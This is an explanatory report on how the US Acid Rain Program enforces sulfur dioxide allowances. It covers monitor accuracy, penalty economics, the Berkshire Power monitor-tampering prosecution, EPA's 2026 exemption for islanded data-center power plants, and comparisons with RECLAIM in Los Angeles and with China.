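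No representative can carefully examine 2,000 hourly records per unit every quarter, so in practice the signed statement mainly obliges the representative to have trustworthy staff and procedures. It does not guarantee that the monitor was right. A representative who asked the right people and had no reason to doubt them has committed no crime if a technician lied. The owners still owe allowances for every ton, because that duty doesn't depend on what anyone knew.

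### The annual count

Plants had to file their last data for 2025 by January 30, 2026, and owners had until March 2 to move allowances into the plant's account, according to EPA's *Key Program Dates & Contacts*. After that date, EPA subtracts one allowance for each ton of sulfur dioxide the plant reported.

The number of tons comes from the plant's filings. The eCFR provides that measurements recorded and reported under Part 75 "shall be used to determine compliance". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Allowance deduction formula* defines "tons emitted" as the total that the plant reported under Part 75. EPA can correct this figure before it makes the deduction, but it doesn't need to take its own measurements.

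According to the eCFR's *Compliance*, EPA deducts the allowances the owner has identified by serial number, or otherwise those with the earliest date of use, until it has covered the tons emitted or emptied the account.

In the program's early years, EPA determined compliance unit by unit, so an owner could be short of allowances at one boiler while holding plenty for the boiler next to it. After three annual counts, EPA (1998) proposed changing how it determined compliance, and a later rule addressed using allowances from other units at the same plant. EPA now determines compliance by plant. Because the penalty allows no discretion, it also applies to clerical mistakes, so it makes sense to have fewer accounts where they can occur.

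### The bill for 100 missing tons

Section 411 of the Clean Air Act sets the penalty for excess emissions at $2,000 per ton in 1990 dollars and requires EPA to raise it with inflation. A Federal Register notice from November 2025 puts it at $5,053 for each excess ton emitted in 2025 and $5,200 for 2026.

Suppose the imaginary unit, the only one at its plant, reports 26,560 tons for 2026, and its owner has 26,460 allowances in the account at the deadline:

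100 tons × $5,200 = $520,000

The owner also owes the 100 missing allowances. At the 2025 auction price of one cent, buying them on time would have cost $1.

The U.S. Code makes the penalty for excess emissions payable "without demand", so the owner must pay even if EPA has not brought a case. According to the 2000 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Excess Emissions*, payment is due by July 1 of the following year, or within 30 days of EPA's notice that it has finished recording allowance transfers, whichever comes first. The money goes to the Treasury.

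A separate procedure covers the missing tons. The eCFR's *Offset plans for excess emissions of sulfur dioxide* gives the representative 60 days after the end of the year, about when the deadline for moving allowances falls, to propose how the plant will make them up. Each day's delay is another violation. The owner can postpone the deduction only by showing that an immediate one would interfere with the reliability of the electricity supply. If the representative files no acceptable plan, the eCFR's *Deduction of allowances to offset excess emissions of sulfur dioxide* has EPA take the tons out of the plant's allowances for the next year.

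The penalty applies to reported tons, whether or not the unit emitted them. In the earlier example of a 48-hour outage, an owner whose monitor had between 80 and 90 percent availability had to report 100 tons that the unit never emitted. Without allowances for them, the owner would owe the same $520,000. At Limestone, where NRG says a broken monitor inflated the 2025 figure, allowances for the extra 12,500 tons would have cost about $125 at that year's auction price, and the penalty for not having them would have been about $63 million.

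Owners have occasionally paid penalties for holding too few allowances to cover their emissions. Schakenbach and his co-authors report that in 2004 the owners of four of the program's 3,391 units were 465 tons short. They paid about $1.4 million, ten times the $139,500 the allowances would have cost.

Each excess ton is a separate violation of the Clean Air Act, and Congress preserved EPA's power to seek civil penalties even after an owner pays the automatic one. An owner who disputes an EPA decision has to go through the agency's appeals procedure before going to court.

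### How regulators prove a breach of an ordinary limit

Enforcement of ordinary emission limits has traditionally been much slower, because the government has to prove that a particular plant broke a particular limit at a particular time. Plants often saved money by delaying compliance. In the late 1970s EPA's administrator, Douglas Costle, said that many of the 3,000 major industrial facilities then violating emission requirements expected penalties and lawsuits to cost them less than control equipment. In 1977 Congress addressed this problem with a penalty equal to what a plant saved by not complying, but EPA had to calculate that amount for each plant.

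Lawyers also disagreed about what counted as proof. An emission limit usually comes with an official test method. To measure the darkness of smoke, a trained observer looks at the plume and estimates how much light it blocks. Companies argued that only the official test could prove a violation, so the government could not enforce the limit against a plant that exceeded it on 300 days but passed on the day of its test. In a 1984 case against Kaiser Steel, a federal court in California restricted the government to evidence from the official method.

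In the 1990 amendments, which also created the Acid Rain Program, Congress told courts setting a penalty to consider how long the violation had lasted, "as established by any credible evidence". EPA followed in 1997 with the credible evidence rule, which removed wording from its general regulations that companies had read as making the official tests the only proof. A regulator or a neighbor could now use monitor records, fuel data or engineering calculations, as long as they bore on whether the plant would have passed the official test at the time.

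In *Sierra Club v. Public Service Company of Colorado* (1995), a court had already accepted a coal plant's own smoke-monitor records as proof of violations. The environmental group had sued the owners of the Hayden plant, who argued that only a trained observer's readings counted. The court disagreed and found more than 19,000 violations over about five years.

Industry groups challenged the 1997 rule in *Clean Air Implementation Project v. EPA*. They argued that it secretly tightened the limits, because regulators had set those limits with a few hours of testing under normal conditions in mind, and a plant that can meet a limit during a test may not be able to meet it every hour of the year. The objection is reasonable, but the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case as premature in 1998 without deciding the point.

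Even with monitor data in evidence, the two sides can dispute what the readings mean. Alabama's regulators used to excuse a plant if its monitor showed smoke above the limit no more than 2 percent of the time. In 2005, after years of litigation over the Tennessee Valley Authority's Colbert plant, a federal appeals court rejected that practice. The state had not made it part of its EPA-approved plan, so readings over the limit were violations.

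This argument is hard to make under the Acid Rain Program, because the law establishes in advance that the monitor's record, with substitute values for any gaps, is the measure of emissions. No one has to infer from it what another test would have found. Industry's objection to the 1997 rule, that counting every hour makes a limit stricter than intended, doesn't apply either, because Congress set the cap in tons per year with continuous measurement in mind.

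The same power plants can still use the older approach of periodic testing for some pollutants. In February 2026 EPA loosened its limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from coal- and oil-fired units. According to J. J. Keller's *EPA repeals stricter Mercury and Air Toxics Standards*, plants can again qualify for less frequent stack tests of soot and toxic metals if they stay below half the limit for three years in a row. A coal plant may therefore have to account for its SO2 emissions every hour but test its soot emissions only occasionally.

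### Citizens and prosecutors

Section 304 of the Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter in federal court, usually after 60 days' notice, and Congress kept that right for the Acid Rain Program. A suit adds little when a plant is simply short of allowances, because the owner owes the penalty anyway. It can do more when EPA overlooks a failure to monitor. Citizens can also use the public hourly record against a plant that breaks an ordinary SO2 limit.

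Kruger and Egenhofer's 2005 comparison of American and European trading systems, *Confidence Through Compliance In Emissions Trading Markets*, notes that environmental groups have used the data to compare companies' emissions and to check where traded allowances lead to more pollution.

Anyone who knowingly makes a false, material statement in a record or report under the program can face prosecution under section 113 of the Clean Air Act and the general federal law against lying to the government. Section 113 also makes it a crime to tamper with a required monitor, falsify its output or fail to install it, with up to two years in prison for a first offense. Schakenbach and his co-authors wrote in 2006 that EPA had not yet needed a criminal penalty in its trading programs. Prosecutors later brought a tampering case over the Berkshire plant.

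Criminal law addresses the weakest point in the chain, which is that the people who test the monitors and prepare the reports work for the owner. EPA requires plants to give notice of planned tests so that officials can observe them. If no officials attend, the threat of prison deters only people who think they might be caught, and the best witnesses usually work at the plant. Sigman's *Monitoring and Enforcement of Climate Policy* (2012) cites research finding that whistleblowers, often employees, account for a high share of the substantive environmental violations that come to light.

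### Whether the penalty is high enough

Sigman, an economist, sets out the standard model of enforcement in a trading program. An owner who leaves a ton uncovered saves the price of an allowance, p. If caught, the owner pays the fine, f, and still has to surrender the allowance. With d as the probability of getting caught, full compliance pays only if:

p < d × (f + p)

Rearranging gives p / (f + p), the lowest probability of detection that makes honest reporting the cheaper choice. The table's 2008 rows use Sigman's figures, and its 2004 row uses the highest auction bid reported by Schakenbach and colleagues.

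| Year | Allowance price | Fine per ton | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $300 | $2,963 | 9% |
| 2008, average | $380 | $3,337 | 10% |
| 2008, maximum | $550 | $3,337 | 14% |
| 2025 | $0.01 | $5,053 | 0.0002% |

In 2006, when allowances cleared at $860 in the auction, the figure was a little over 20 percent.

How demanding these figures are depends on how the owner breaks the rule. An owner who reports truthfully and is short of allowances is certain to be caught, because a computer compares reported emissions with allowances held. With d equal to 1, any fine above zero would be enough, and this one was six to ten times the price of an allowance in 2004 and 2008. The owner also owes the missing tons, so paying the fine is always worse than buying the allowance. Without that requirement, an owner could just pay the fine whenever allowances cost more.

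The automatic penalty applies only to recorded tons, so an owner who under-reports is much less likely to be caught. The legal scholar McAllister warns in *The enforcement challenge of cap-and-trade regulation*, a study of how to police a future carbon market, that the temptation to under-report grows with the price of an allowance. To keep the deterrent the same, the regulator has to raise the penalty or the chance of detection in proportion to that price. Congress indexed the penalty to consumer prices, not allowance prices, so it hardly changed as allowances went from about $200 in 1999 to $860 in 2006.

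Sigman cites a 2002 study by the economists Stranlund, Chavez and Field, who made similar calculations for the SO2 program and also looked at RECLAIM, a Los Angeles trading market for air pollutants. Only 85 to 95 percent of RECLAIM sources complied in the early years. The economists blamed penalties that were less automatic and too low relative to the price of permits, which supports the American design for SO2. But compliance rates reflect only the shortages the regulator could see, so the comparison provides little evidence about unreported emissions.

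A fine can also deter owners who did not receive it. In a 2005 study of water pollution from pulp and paper mills, Shimshack and Ward found that one additional fine cut violations statewide by about two-thirds the following year. The effect depends on other owners hearing of the fine and concluding that the regulator is serious. EPA and the Justice Department took up only nine monitoring-related cases in the program's first ten years, so plants had few examples to learn from.

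For a 1 percent chance of detection to be enough to deter violations, the fine would have had to be about $37,600 a ton at the 2008 average price. Sigman gives several reasons why governments rarely set fines that high. A company can't pay more than it has, very large fines look unfair, and they give the violator more reason to fight in court. Court fights would be a particular problem here because EPA wants to settle accounts every year without waiting for judges.

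The fine on excess tons therefore deters owners very well from running short of permits, but only weakly from lying. Owners who might lie have to fear being caught by the test crew, EPA's statistical screening, a field audit or a colleague who reports them, and then facing civil and criminal penalties. Sigman suspects that reputation also matters, because firms in trading programs comply more than the official fines alone would explain. At present an owner has almost nothing to gain from hiding SO2, whatever the odds of being caught. A regulator who copied the American penalty into a market with expensive permits would need to spend much more on detecting false reports. Kruger and Egenhofer report that about 75 percent of the staff resources in EPA's SO2 and NOx trading programs, some 75 people including regional and state officials, already went into measuring, verifying and tracking emissions.

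### Exceptions by petition

Kruger and Egenhofer contrast automatic penalties with traditional American regulation, in which a plant that violates its limit negotiates for an exemption. Program administrators told them that certainty about penalties leads companies to put their effort into finding cheap ways to comply rather than into lobbying and lawsuits. But Part 75 does let an owner petition EPA to approve another method of measuring or calculating emissions, for instance in place of the maximum values that a plant must otherwise report when it misses a deadline for testing a new monitor.

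Schakenbach and his co-authors argue that a strict program needs to let plants petition for exceptions. No rule can anticipate every stack and fuel, and forcing an unusual plant into the standard method could produce worse data at a higher cost. When they wrote, EPA was answering several petitions a month and refusing those that contradicted a clear provision. They also found that most violations came from misunderstanding the rules, and that plants on good terms with EPA often reported problems that would otherwise have gone unreported. An enforcement case, by contrast, could take 40 hours or more of staff time and often delayed the plant's emission cuts.

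Petitions could bring back the bargaining that the automatic penalty was meant to end. A company with good engineers and lawyers can present its case better than a small municipal utility can, and the staff who decide whether to refuse a plant's petition also want a cooperative relationship with the plant. The damage is limited, though, because petitions concern how emissions are measured and don't change the penalty Congress set for each ton an owner fails to cover with allowances.

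## How reliable the American record has been

Owners have almost never paid the automatic penalty, because they have almost always held enough allowances. All 398 units held enough in 1999, the last year of the program's first phase, according to EPA's *1999 Compliance Report* (2000). One unit fell short in 2003, as EPA's *Acid Rain Program 2003 Progress Report* records, and four did in 2004. Power Magazine, a trade publication, reported that all 3,572 units complied in 2008. EPA's *Progress Reports* give a compliance rate of 100 percent for 2016, and its *2019 Power Sector Programs* gives the same rate for 2019. EPA found full compliance again in 2021 and 2022.

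| Year | Short of allowances | SO2 emitted, million tons | Allowances issued for the year, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | None of 398 units | 4.94 | 6.99 |
| 2003 | 1 unit | 10.6 | 9.48 |
| 2004 | 4 of 3,391 units | 10.3 | 9.54 |
| 2008 | None of 3,572 units | 7.6 | 9.48 |
| 2016 | No plants | 1.5 | 8.95 |
| 2019 | No plants | 0.95 | 8.95 |
| 2022 | No plants | 0.85 | 8.95 |

The 2022 tonnage comes from EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2024) and may include a few plants outside the Acid Rain Program. EPA also warns that its 2022 compliance rate reflects the data it had at the deadline and may leave out plants' later corrections.

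### Strict rules or cheap allowances

The later rows provide very little evidence about the rules, because complying was easy by then. In 2019 plants emitted about 11 percent of the cap, and allowances cost next to nothing. An owner would have had to overlook both the deadline and EPA's warnings to end up with too few allowances.

The best test came in 2003 and 2004, when plants emitted more than each year's new allowances covered and had to use allowances saved from earlier years. According to EPA's *Acid Rain Program 2004 Progress Report* (2005), the stock of saved allowances fell from 7.6 million to 6.9 million over the 2004 compliance year. The price more than tripled during 2004, from about $215 to about $700, mostly because traders expected a stricter rule to follow. Even so, 99.9 percent of units complied, and the 465 tons not covered by allowances were less than 0.005 percent of emissions.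 Cheap allowances can't explain that record, so the automatic penalty and the annual count probably explain most of it.

But allowances were plentiful even in 2004, when owners had 17.1 million available and used 10.3 million. From 1995 through 2004, they never used more than about 61 percent of what was available. An owner who used an allowance still gave up the chance to sell it, but anyone who was short could find a seller. The program has never had a year in which allowances were scarce, so nobody knows how many owners would have come up short in one.

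These rates also count only reported tons, so hidden emissions don't affect them.

### How close the monitors are to the truth

EPA's main evidence that the reported tons are right comes from the relative accuracy test audits. In 1999 the median result was 3.0 percent for SO2 monitors, 3.2 percent for flow monitors and 3.6 percent for NOx monitors. These figures include an allowance for scatter between runs, so the typical monitor's average reading was even closer to the reference. The results seem to have improved slightly by 2006, when Schakenbach and his co-authors put the average at 2.5 percent or better.

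The median doesn't show how inaccurate the worse half of the monitors were, and owners can tune a monitor before the test crew arrives. A more serious limitation is that the test measures agreement with the reference method. In its report on 1999, EPA described the correction for monitors that read low as a way "to eliminate any systematic errors," but the correction can eliminate only errors that the reference method doesn't share.

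Suppose the test crew's method reads gas flow 5 percent too high, and the flow monitor on the imaginary coal unit is exactly right. The monitor appears to read about 5 percent low, so it fails the bias test, and the owner has to multiply its readings by about 1.05 until the next test. The unit now reports about 27,890 tons a year instead of the correct 26,560.

If the crew's method reads 5 percent too low, the same monitor appears to read high. It passes the bias test and would normally pass the accuracy test too, so the rule doesn't require a correction. But the owner seems to be surrendering too many allowances, and so has good reason to adjust the monitor down to match the crew. The error reaches the record either way, and calculations on the nine runs can't reveal it because both sets of readings depend on the same flawed method.

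A shared error also distorts the national total more than independent errors do. If 460 coal units of equal size each had an independent random error of 5 percent, the errors would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be off by about 0.2 percent (5 divided by the square root of 460). If the reference method gave all 460 monitors the same 5 percent error, the total would be off by the full 5 percent.

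This is most likely to happen with flow measurements. In the traditional reference method, the crew pushes a metal probe into the stack and calculates the speed of the gas from the pressure difference between the probe's upstream and downstream sides. Gas that has just come around a bend swirls as it rises, and the probe tends to read high because it responds partly to the sideways motion as well as the upward flow. In 1999 EPA approved additional methods that account for the angle of the gas and for slower gas near the wall. They are optional, but they usually lower the reported tons, so an owner whose stack has a lot of swirl has a reason to pay for them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has since built a scale model of a smokestack, in which engineers know the true flow, to measure each kind of probe's error.

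### Checking the monitors against the coal

CO2 emissions can be checked independently of the stack monitors by estimating them from the coal burned. Nearly all the carbon in coal leaves the plant as CO2, and the usual pollution controls don't remove it, so the amount and quality of the coal give a good estimate of emissions. This method works badly for SO2 at a plant with a scrubber, but the CO2 comparison is still relevant to SO2 because a plant uses the same flow reading to calculate emissions of both gases.

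Ackerman and Sundquist (2008), in *Comparison of Two U.S. Power-Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions Data Sets*, compared EPA's figures for 2004, many of them from stack monitors, with Energy Information Administration figures based on fuel records. The national totals differed by 3.5 percent, but the average absolute difference at individual plants was 16.9 percent. Some of that gap came from differences in accounting, for example at plants that sell heat as well as electricity, so it overstates the error in the monitors.

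Quick (2014) made a cleaner comparison in *Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants*, using 2009 data. The monitored and fuel-based figures differed by plus or minus 10.8 percent at individual plants. Quick estimated the error in the fuel-based figures at about 1.6 percent for the average plant and concluded that they were more accurate. The gap also varied systematically with the reference method used to certify the flow monitors, as one would expect if flaws in that method were passing into the monitors. But Quick found that this didn't explain the whole gap.

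A 10.8 percent error in flow at the imaginary coal unit would equal about 2,870 tons of SO2 a year, far more than an error of 3 percent, the median test result. Part of the gap Quick found must come from the CO2 monitors and the coal records, so the flow error is probably smaller. Still, owners of neighboring plants may well have surrendered noticeably different numbers of allowances for the same actual emissions. This is more a problem of fairness between plants than a threat to the cap, because errors in both directions partly cancel in the total and the traditional probe tends to overstate emissions.

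### The Berkshire Power case

All of those errors can occur without dishonesty, but staff at Berkshire Power, a gas-fired plant of about 245 megawatts in Agawam, Massachusetts, deliberately made the monitors read low for more than two years.

Berkshire Power Company owned the plant and hired Power Plant Management Services to manage it. A contractor, Wood Group, employed nearly everyone who worked there from January 2009. The management company's general manager on site was in practice the person in charge, and he directed the fraud. Federal prosecutors noted in the charging document, *United States of America v. Berkshire Power Company, LLC* (2016), that he was also the plant's designated representative, the person whose signature was supposed to guarantee the emissions reports.

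The motive was the plant's permit limit on hourly emissions of nitrogen oxides, not SO2 allowances, which a gas plant hardly needs. The equipment that removed the nitrogen oxides was failing. One of the catalysts had come loose from its mounting, so exhaust gas could bypass it. To comply honestly, the plant would have had to shut down for repairs or run at lower power, and both would have cost money. Until June 2010 the plant also had a contract with New England's grid operator that paid up to $26 million a year, mainly for being available to run, so time spent on repairs was expensive.

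On the general manager's instructions, staff biased some of the monitors so that the plant appeared to be within its limits, and they increased the bias when the equipment got worse in 2010. They removed the bias before the annual accuracy tests in 2009 and 2010 and restored it after each one. The monitors therefore passed the 2009 test, which an outside company carried out under the supervision of state officials.

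The general manager also deceived the grid operator. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) lists at least 16 periods of maintenance that the plant concealed between January 2008 and March 2011, one of them lasting 86 hours. If the grid operator called for power during one of these periods, control-room staff had orders to act as if the plant could start. In March 2009 a new plant manager employed by Wood Group objected that this was probably illegal and took notes on the conversations. The notes reached the head of the management company, who left the general manager in charge of dealing with the grid operator.

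### How the scheme came to light

The tampering ended in March 2011, when the general manager lost his position after the discovery of possible environmental violations. Wood Group led the disclosure to EPA and the state, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Agree to Plead* (2016). The state's environmental commissioner later credited inspectors with helping to detect the scheme. But the case more likely began with Wood Group's disclosure, since prosecutors reached a civil settlement with the company partly because it had come forward.

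The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission got its tip later and from a different source, a referral from the U.S. Attorney's Office. Criminal investigators already looking into the monitors had found a second fraud, false statements to the grid operator. The commission opened its own investigation in June 2014.

The criminal cases ended in 2017. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, announced the companies' sentences in *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Sentenced for Tampering* and the employees' sentences in *Former Berkshire Power Manager Sentenced For Conspiring to Tamper with Air Pollution Monitors* and *Former Berkshire Power Technician Sentenced for Conspiring to Tamper with Air Pollution Monitors*.

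| Party | Plea | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Berkshire Power Company (owner) | Guilty, May 2016 | $2.75 million fine; $750,000 for replacing polluting wood stoves |
| Power Plant Management Services | Guilty, May 2016 | $500,000 fine; $250,000 for the same purpose |
| Operations and maintenance manager | Guilty, May 2016 | 30 months' probation; $5,000 fine |
| Instrument technician | Guilty, March 2015 | One year's probation |
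| Wood Group, by then EthosEnergy | None; civil settlement without admitting the allegations | $1.1 million penalty; $200,000 for electric-vehicle chargers |

The owner and the management company also paid about $3 million to settle the energy case, bringing their total payments to about $8.5 million. The grid operator had to return about $1 million of that settlement to the region's electricity buyers. The management company's guilty plea included the first criminal charges brought under the Federal Power Act for false statements of this kind. The two employees who were sentenced had been following the general manager's instructions, and neither went to prison. The announcements include no estimate of how much the owner gained by putting off repairs, so it is hard to say whether the fraud would have been profitable if it had lasted another year.

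### Cheating that nobody finds

Every routine safeguard at Berkshire failed. The daily tests raised no effective alarm, and the monitor passed the independent crew's test while state officials watched. A field audit might have found something in the maintenance logs, but EPA visits only a few plants a year. A company whose employees had taken part in the scheme reported it, and that company had a lot to lose if someone else reported it first.

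One exposed case is weak evidence of how common such fraud is. It would suggest about ten schemes in total, or roughly 1 percent of the plants in the program, if insiders expose one scheme in ten, but about a hundred, or nearly a tenth of the plants, if they expose one in a hundred. The public record does not show which rate is closer to the truth.

There are some reasons to favor the lower number. Falsifying a monitor takes continual work by people who know that it is wrong, and hiding it from an annual test takes even more. At Berkshire, at least three people from two different companies knew about the tampering. But tampering might stay secret longer at a plant whose owner employs everyone directly. Berkshire's owner was also gaining from a fairly small misreading on a gas plant, whereas a large coal plant could have gained far more in 2006, when SO2 allowances cleared at $860.

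EPA could check for this kind of fraud in data it already has. If a plant removes a bias before each audit and restores it afterward, its readings should rise just before the audit crew arrives and fall soon after it leaves, with no matching change in fuel or output. A single rise and fall would not prove fraud, because honest technicians also adjust monitors before a test, but the same pattern every year would be a good reason for an unannounced inspection.

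### Power plants outside the grid

Even a perfect record covers only the plants that the law puts in the program. In a memorandum dated July 16, 2026, EPA concluded that the Acid Rain Program doesn't apply to power plants "not connected in any way to the larger electricity grid." The industry calls these plants "islanded." Their number is growing fast, and many will supply a single AI data center. EPA's example was a planned gas plant of about 500 megawatts next to a data center owned by another company.

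EPA's argument depends on three definitions, which the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program sets out in *EPA Released Guidance Exempting “Islanded” Power Generation from Acid Rain Program* (2026). The program covers units that a utility owns or operates and that serve a generator producing electricity for sale. A generator is a device that the plant had to report, or would have had to, on the 1990 edition of an Energy Department form. That form defines an electric utility as an entity that produces or sells power "primarily for use by the public." A plant with one private customer doesn't serve the public, so EPA reasons that its owner would not have had to fill in the form and that its turbines don't count as generators.

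Earthjustice and NRDC asked EPA to withdraw the memorandum in a letter, *Acid Rain Program and “Islanded” Power Generation Facilities* (2026). They argue that the program has its own definition of a utility, which is any person who sells electricity. In their view, the regulations borrow only the word "generator" from the form, and the form's narrower definition of a utility applies only "for the purpose of this report."

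The groups have a strong argument about the word "sells." EPA (2026) stated in its press release that islanded plants don't sell electricity, but the plant in its own example would supply a data center owned by someone else, presumably for money. EPA's argument about the form is better than its argument about "sells." Whether a device would have had to appear in a report depends on who had to file the report, and the form's definition of a utility, written for that purpose, is a sensible guide. A court could reasonably rule for either side.

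EPA presents the memorandum as a clarification, and Grist reported that several experts agree islanded plants were never in the program, which Congress aimed at utilities and which at first mostly covered old coal plants. If they are right, the gap dates from 1990 and went unnoticed because hardly anyone wanted to build a large power plant for one customer. Engadget's *The Trump administration is exempting data centers from pollution laws* reports that nearly 60 such plants are now running or under construction, which would be about a twentieth of the number of plants in the program in 2023. Grist's list of proposed data-center plants includes some very large ones, such as a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant in Ohio for OpenAI and a 7.65-gigawatt one in Texas for Amazon, though it isn't clear that either will stay off the grid completely.

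### What would go unmeasured

The exemption will have almost no effect on SO2. If the 500-megawatt plant burned 5,000 million Btu of pipeline gas an hour for 8,000 hours a year, it would report 12 tons of SO2 at the program's default rate and need 12 allowances, which would have cost 12 cents at the 2025 auction price. The program would not have limited the plant's nitrogen oxides either, because its limits on those apply only to coal units. Engadget reported that such plants no longer have to reduce either pollutant, which makes the change sound bigger than it is.

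*EPA Clarifies Acid Rain Program Applicability for Islanded Power Generation Facilities* (Thomas 2026), a law-firm summary, lists monitoring, recordkeeping and reporting among the duties that qualifying plants can avoid. When a plant avoids them, the public loses an hourly record of its nitrogen oxide and CO2 emissions, heat input and output. Because an islanded plant serves one customer, that record would also have shown roughly how much electricity the data center was using each hour.

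Mindy Goldstein, who directs the environmental law program at Emory University, told Grist that states can require this kind of continuous monitoring only through the Acid Rain Program or another program that covers fewer states. Joe Goffman, a former EPA official, expects that local regulators will have to find another way to learn what the plants emit. Goldstein also pointed out that the guidance isn't binding and that states may go beyond the federal minimum, so the effect will depend partly on what each state's own rules allow.

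Other parts of the Clean Air Act still apply. A law firm's alert on Mondaq (2026) lists preconstruction permits for new sources and federal emission standards for new equipment and for hazardous pollutants. Some of these require monitoring, but how much depends on how regulators classify the plant. In San Antonio, three environmental and consumer groups gave notice in July 2026 that they intended to sue over two data center campuses with their own gas plants and 151 backup diesel generators. They allege that the developers split the projects among several minor-source permits and so avoided the stricter permit, which would have required more monitoring and a public hearing.

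The savings look small next to the cost of running such a plant. At EPA's estimate of $73,200 a year for a gas unit with a continuous NOx monitor, a plant with ten turbines would save about $730,000 a year. Its fuel alone would cost about $120 million a year if gas cost $3 per million Btu. A developer in a hurry may care more about avoiding one more permit, and EPA emphasizes the benefit of speed.

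The exemption may not last. EPA issued the memorandum without the public comment that a formal rule requires, and the law firm's lawyers think this makes it easier to challenge in court and easier for a later administration to reverse. EPA cautions that the memorandum isn't a final decision about any particular plant, and that a plant may come under the program if it later connects to the grid. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* (2026) still listed the memorandum as of October 1, nearly a month after the groups asked for its withdrawal.

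## The same monitors under other regulators

The quality of the American record could be due to the monitors or to the institutions around them. Regulators in Los Angeles, China and India have required similar stack monitors under different rules, and the European Union runs a carbon market mostly without them.

### Los Angeles

RECLAIM, the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, began capping nitrogen oxides and sulfur oxides from industrial sites around Los Angeles in 1994. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, the local air regulator, modeled its rules largely on the Acid Rain Program. The largest sources, which accounted for 98 percent of the sulfur oxides and 84 percent of the nitrogen oxides, had to install continuous monitors, calibrate them daily and put them through a RATA twice a year. Missing data were replaced with punitive substitute values. The largest sources also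 had to report data daily, whereas power plants in the Acid Rain Program report quarterly.

McAllister, in *Enforcing Cap-and-Trade* (2010), compared the enforcement records of the two programs, using 949 violation notices that the district issued for 1994 through 2006.

| | Acid Rain Program | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,536 units in 2007 | About 330 facilities |
| Cases of excess emissions, first 13 years | 23 | 316 |
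| Penalties in those cases | $3.4 million | $32 million |
| Monitoring and reporting cases closed by mid-2005 | 9 | 375 |

Owners in the Acid Rain Program came up short of allowances about once in every 1,200 unit-years, and RECLAIM facilities about once in every 13 facility-years. A typical RECLAIM facility contained about a dozen sources, so it had more chances to come up short, but even per source the RECLAIM rate was roughly seven times as high.

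The monitors also worked less well under RECLAIM. In the first few years, about 20 percent of its emissions data was filled in under the rules for missing data, because monitors were installed late or had technical faults. From 1998 through 2005 the average was still 6.3 percent. American power plants used substitute values for about 1 percent of hours in the late 2010s, but by then they had two decades of practice.

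District staff had planned to screen the reports by computer and inspect sites where something looked odd, as EPA does. But the sites used so many kinds of equipment and methods that staff couldn't write one program to check all the reports. They ended up auditing every facility after each year ended, and a team of inspectors could spend weeks on one audit. The audits found software bugs, failed analyzers, improper calibrations and wrong calculations.

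On average, 17 months passed between a violation and the notice, and the district took another 13 to close the case. (Inspectors often dated a violation to the first day of the year, which lengthens the first figure.) Daily data did little to speed up enforcement because the district didn't trust the figures until its inspectors had reviewed the records.

RECLAIM had so many more violations for several possible reasons. One is that allowances became scarce during the California electricity crisis of 2000, when power plants ran harder, allowance prices soared, emissions exceeded the cap, and 50 facilities held too few allowances. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because 42 facilities had held too few in 1996, well before the cap became tight. Another possible reason is that the penalty wasn't automatic. The district could seek up to $75,000 a day but had to weigh mitigating factors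 and negotiate, and the median settlement was $4,600. The daily reporting deadline may also have added to the count, since late or missing reports were the most common reason for a notice.

The most important explanation for the American record is that the district looked harder for violations than EPA did. Its inspectors went through every facility's records each year, and 78 percent of facilities received at least one notice. EPA relied on electronic checks and visited few plants. An EPA enforcement official told McAllister that violations in the Acid Rain Program were a low priority because pursuing them would bring no further environmental gains. The program's nearly spotless record may therefore be partly due to a lack of searching. On the other hand, the inspector general's 2019 audit found no unsupported test results. Power plants probably kept better records than the mixture of sites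 in Los Angeles, but the difference was smaller than the case counts suggest.

### China

China's environment ministry began requiring continuous monitors at high-emitting plants in 2007. From the end of 2013, 14,410 firms had to upload hourly concentrations to public provincial websites. Outsiders could therefore see Chinese data much sooner after measurement than American data. But early studies found that local environmental bureaus took too little part in the initial testing of the monitors and had too few staff for thorough field inspections.

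On July 1, 2014, China's limit on SO2 in the stack gas of existing coal plants fell from 400 milligrams per cubic meter to 200. In "key regions," the most polluted and populous areas, it fell to 50. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, tested whether the monitors' readings matched those from a NASA satellite. They used monitor data for 256 plants in four provinces from November 2013 to July 2016, and averaged the satellite's SO2 readings within 35 kilometers of each plant.

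The satellite can't separate a plant from its neighbors, so the comparison used only the 35 plants that accounted for at least half of the power capacity in their circle. The table gives the changes after the deadline in log points. A fall of 32.5 log points is about 28 percent, and a fall of 50.9 is about 40 percent.

| Region | New limit, mg per cubic meter | Change in monitor readings | Change in satellite readings |
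|---|---|---|---|
| Non-key | 200 | −32.5 | −20.8 |
| Key | 50 | −50.9 | +0.4 |

In the non-key regions, the two sources agreed fairly well. When the researchers kept only plants with at least 70 percent of the nearby capacity, both showed a fall of about 27 log points. In the key regions, the monitors recorded a larger fall, but the satellite recorded no change.

The most likely explanation is that some plants in the key regions falsified or left out readings because the new limit was hard to meet. Karplus and colleagues found another sign of this among plants that stopped reporting for an average of 19 days, saying that their pollution controls weren't working properly. In the key regions, these plants reported much better compliance after the gap than before it, while in the non-key regions their reported compliance hardly changed.

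The researchers tested some innocent explanations. Emissions from nearby factories didn't rise enough to hide a real fall at the plants, and leaving out the winter months, when heating boilers run, made little difference. They couldn't rule out that plants had moved production to dirtier boilers without monitors. Every reading could then be accurate even though the plant's total was wrong. The Acid Rain Program avoids this problem by requiring every covered unit to account for its emissions.

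The key regions also supplied only 190 of the 901 monthly observations from the 35 plants, or about seven plants' worth. The margin of error on the satellite result allows for a real fall of up to about 19 log points. The monitor figure is even less certain, so the evidence for misreporting is suggestive but not conclusive.

Many plants did report their own violations. In the key regions, the share of hours in which plants reported meeting the limit dropped from 100 percent to about 50 percent after the deadline. Reported compliance was lowest at smaller plants controlled by county governments, typically ones that also supply heat, where one part of local government had to police another.

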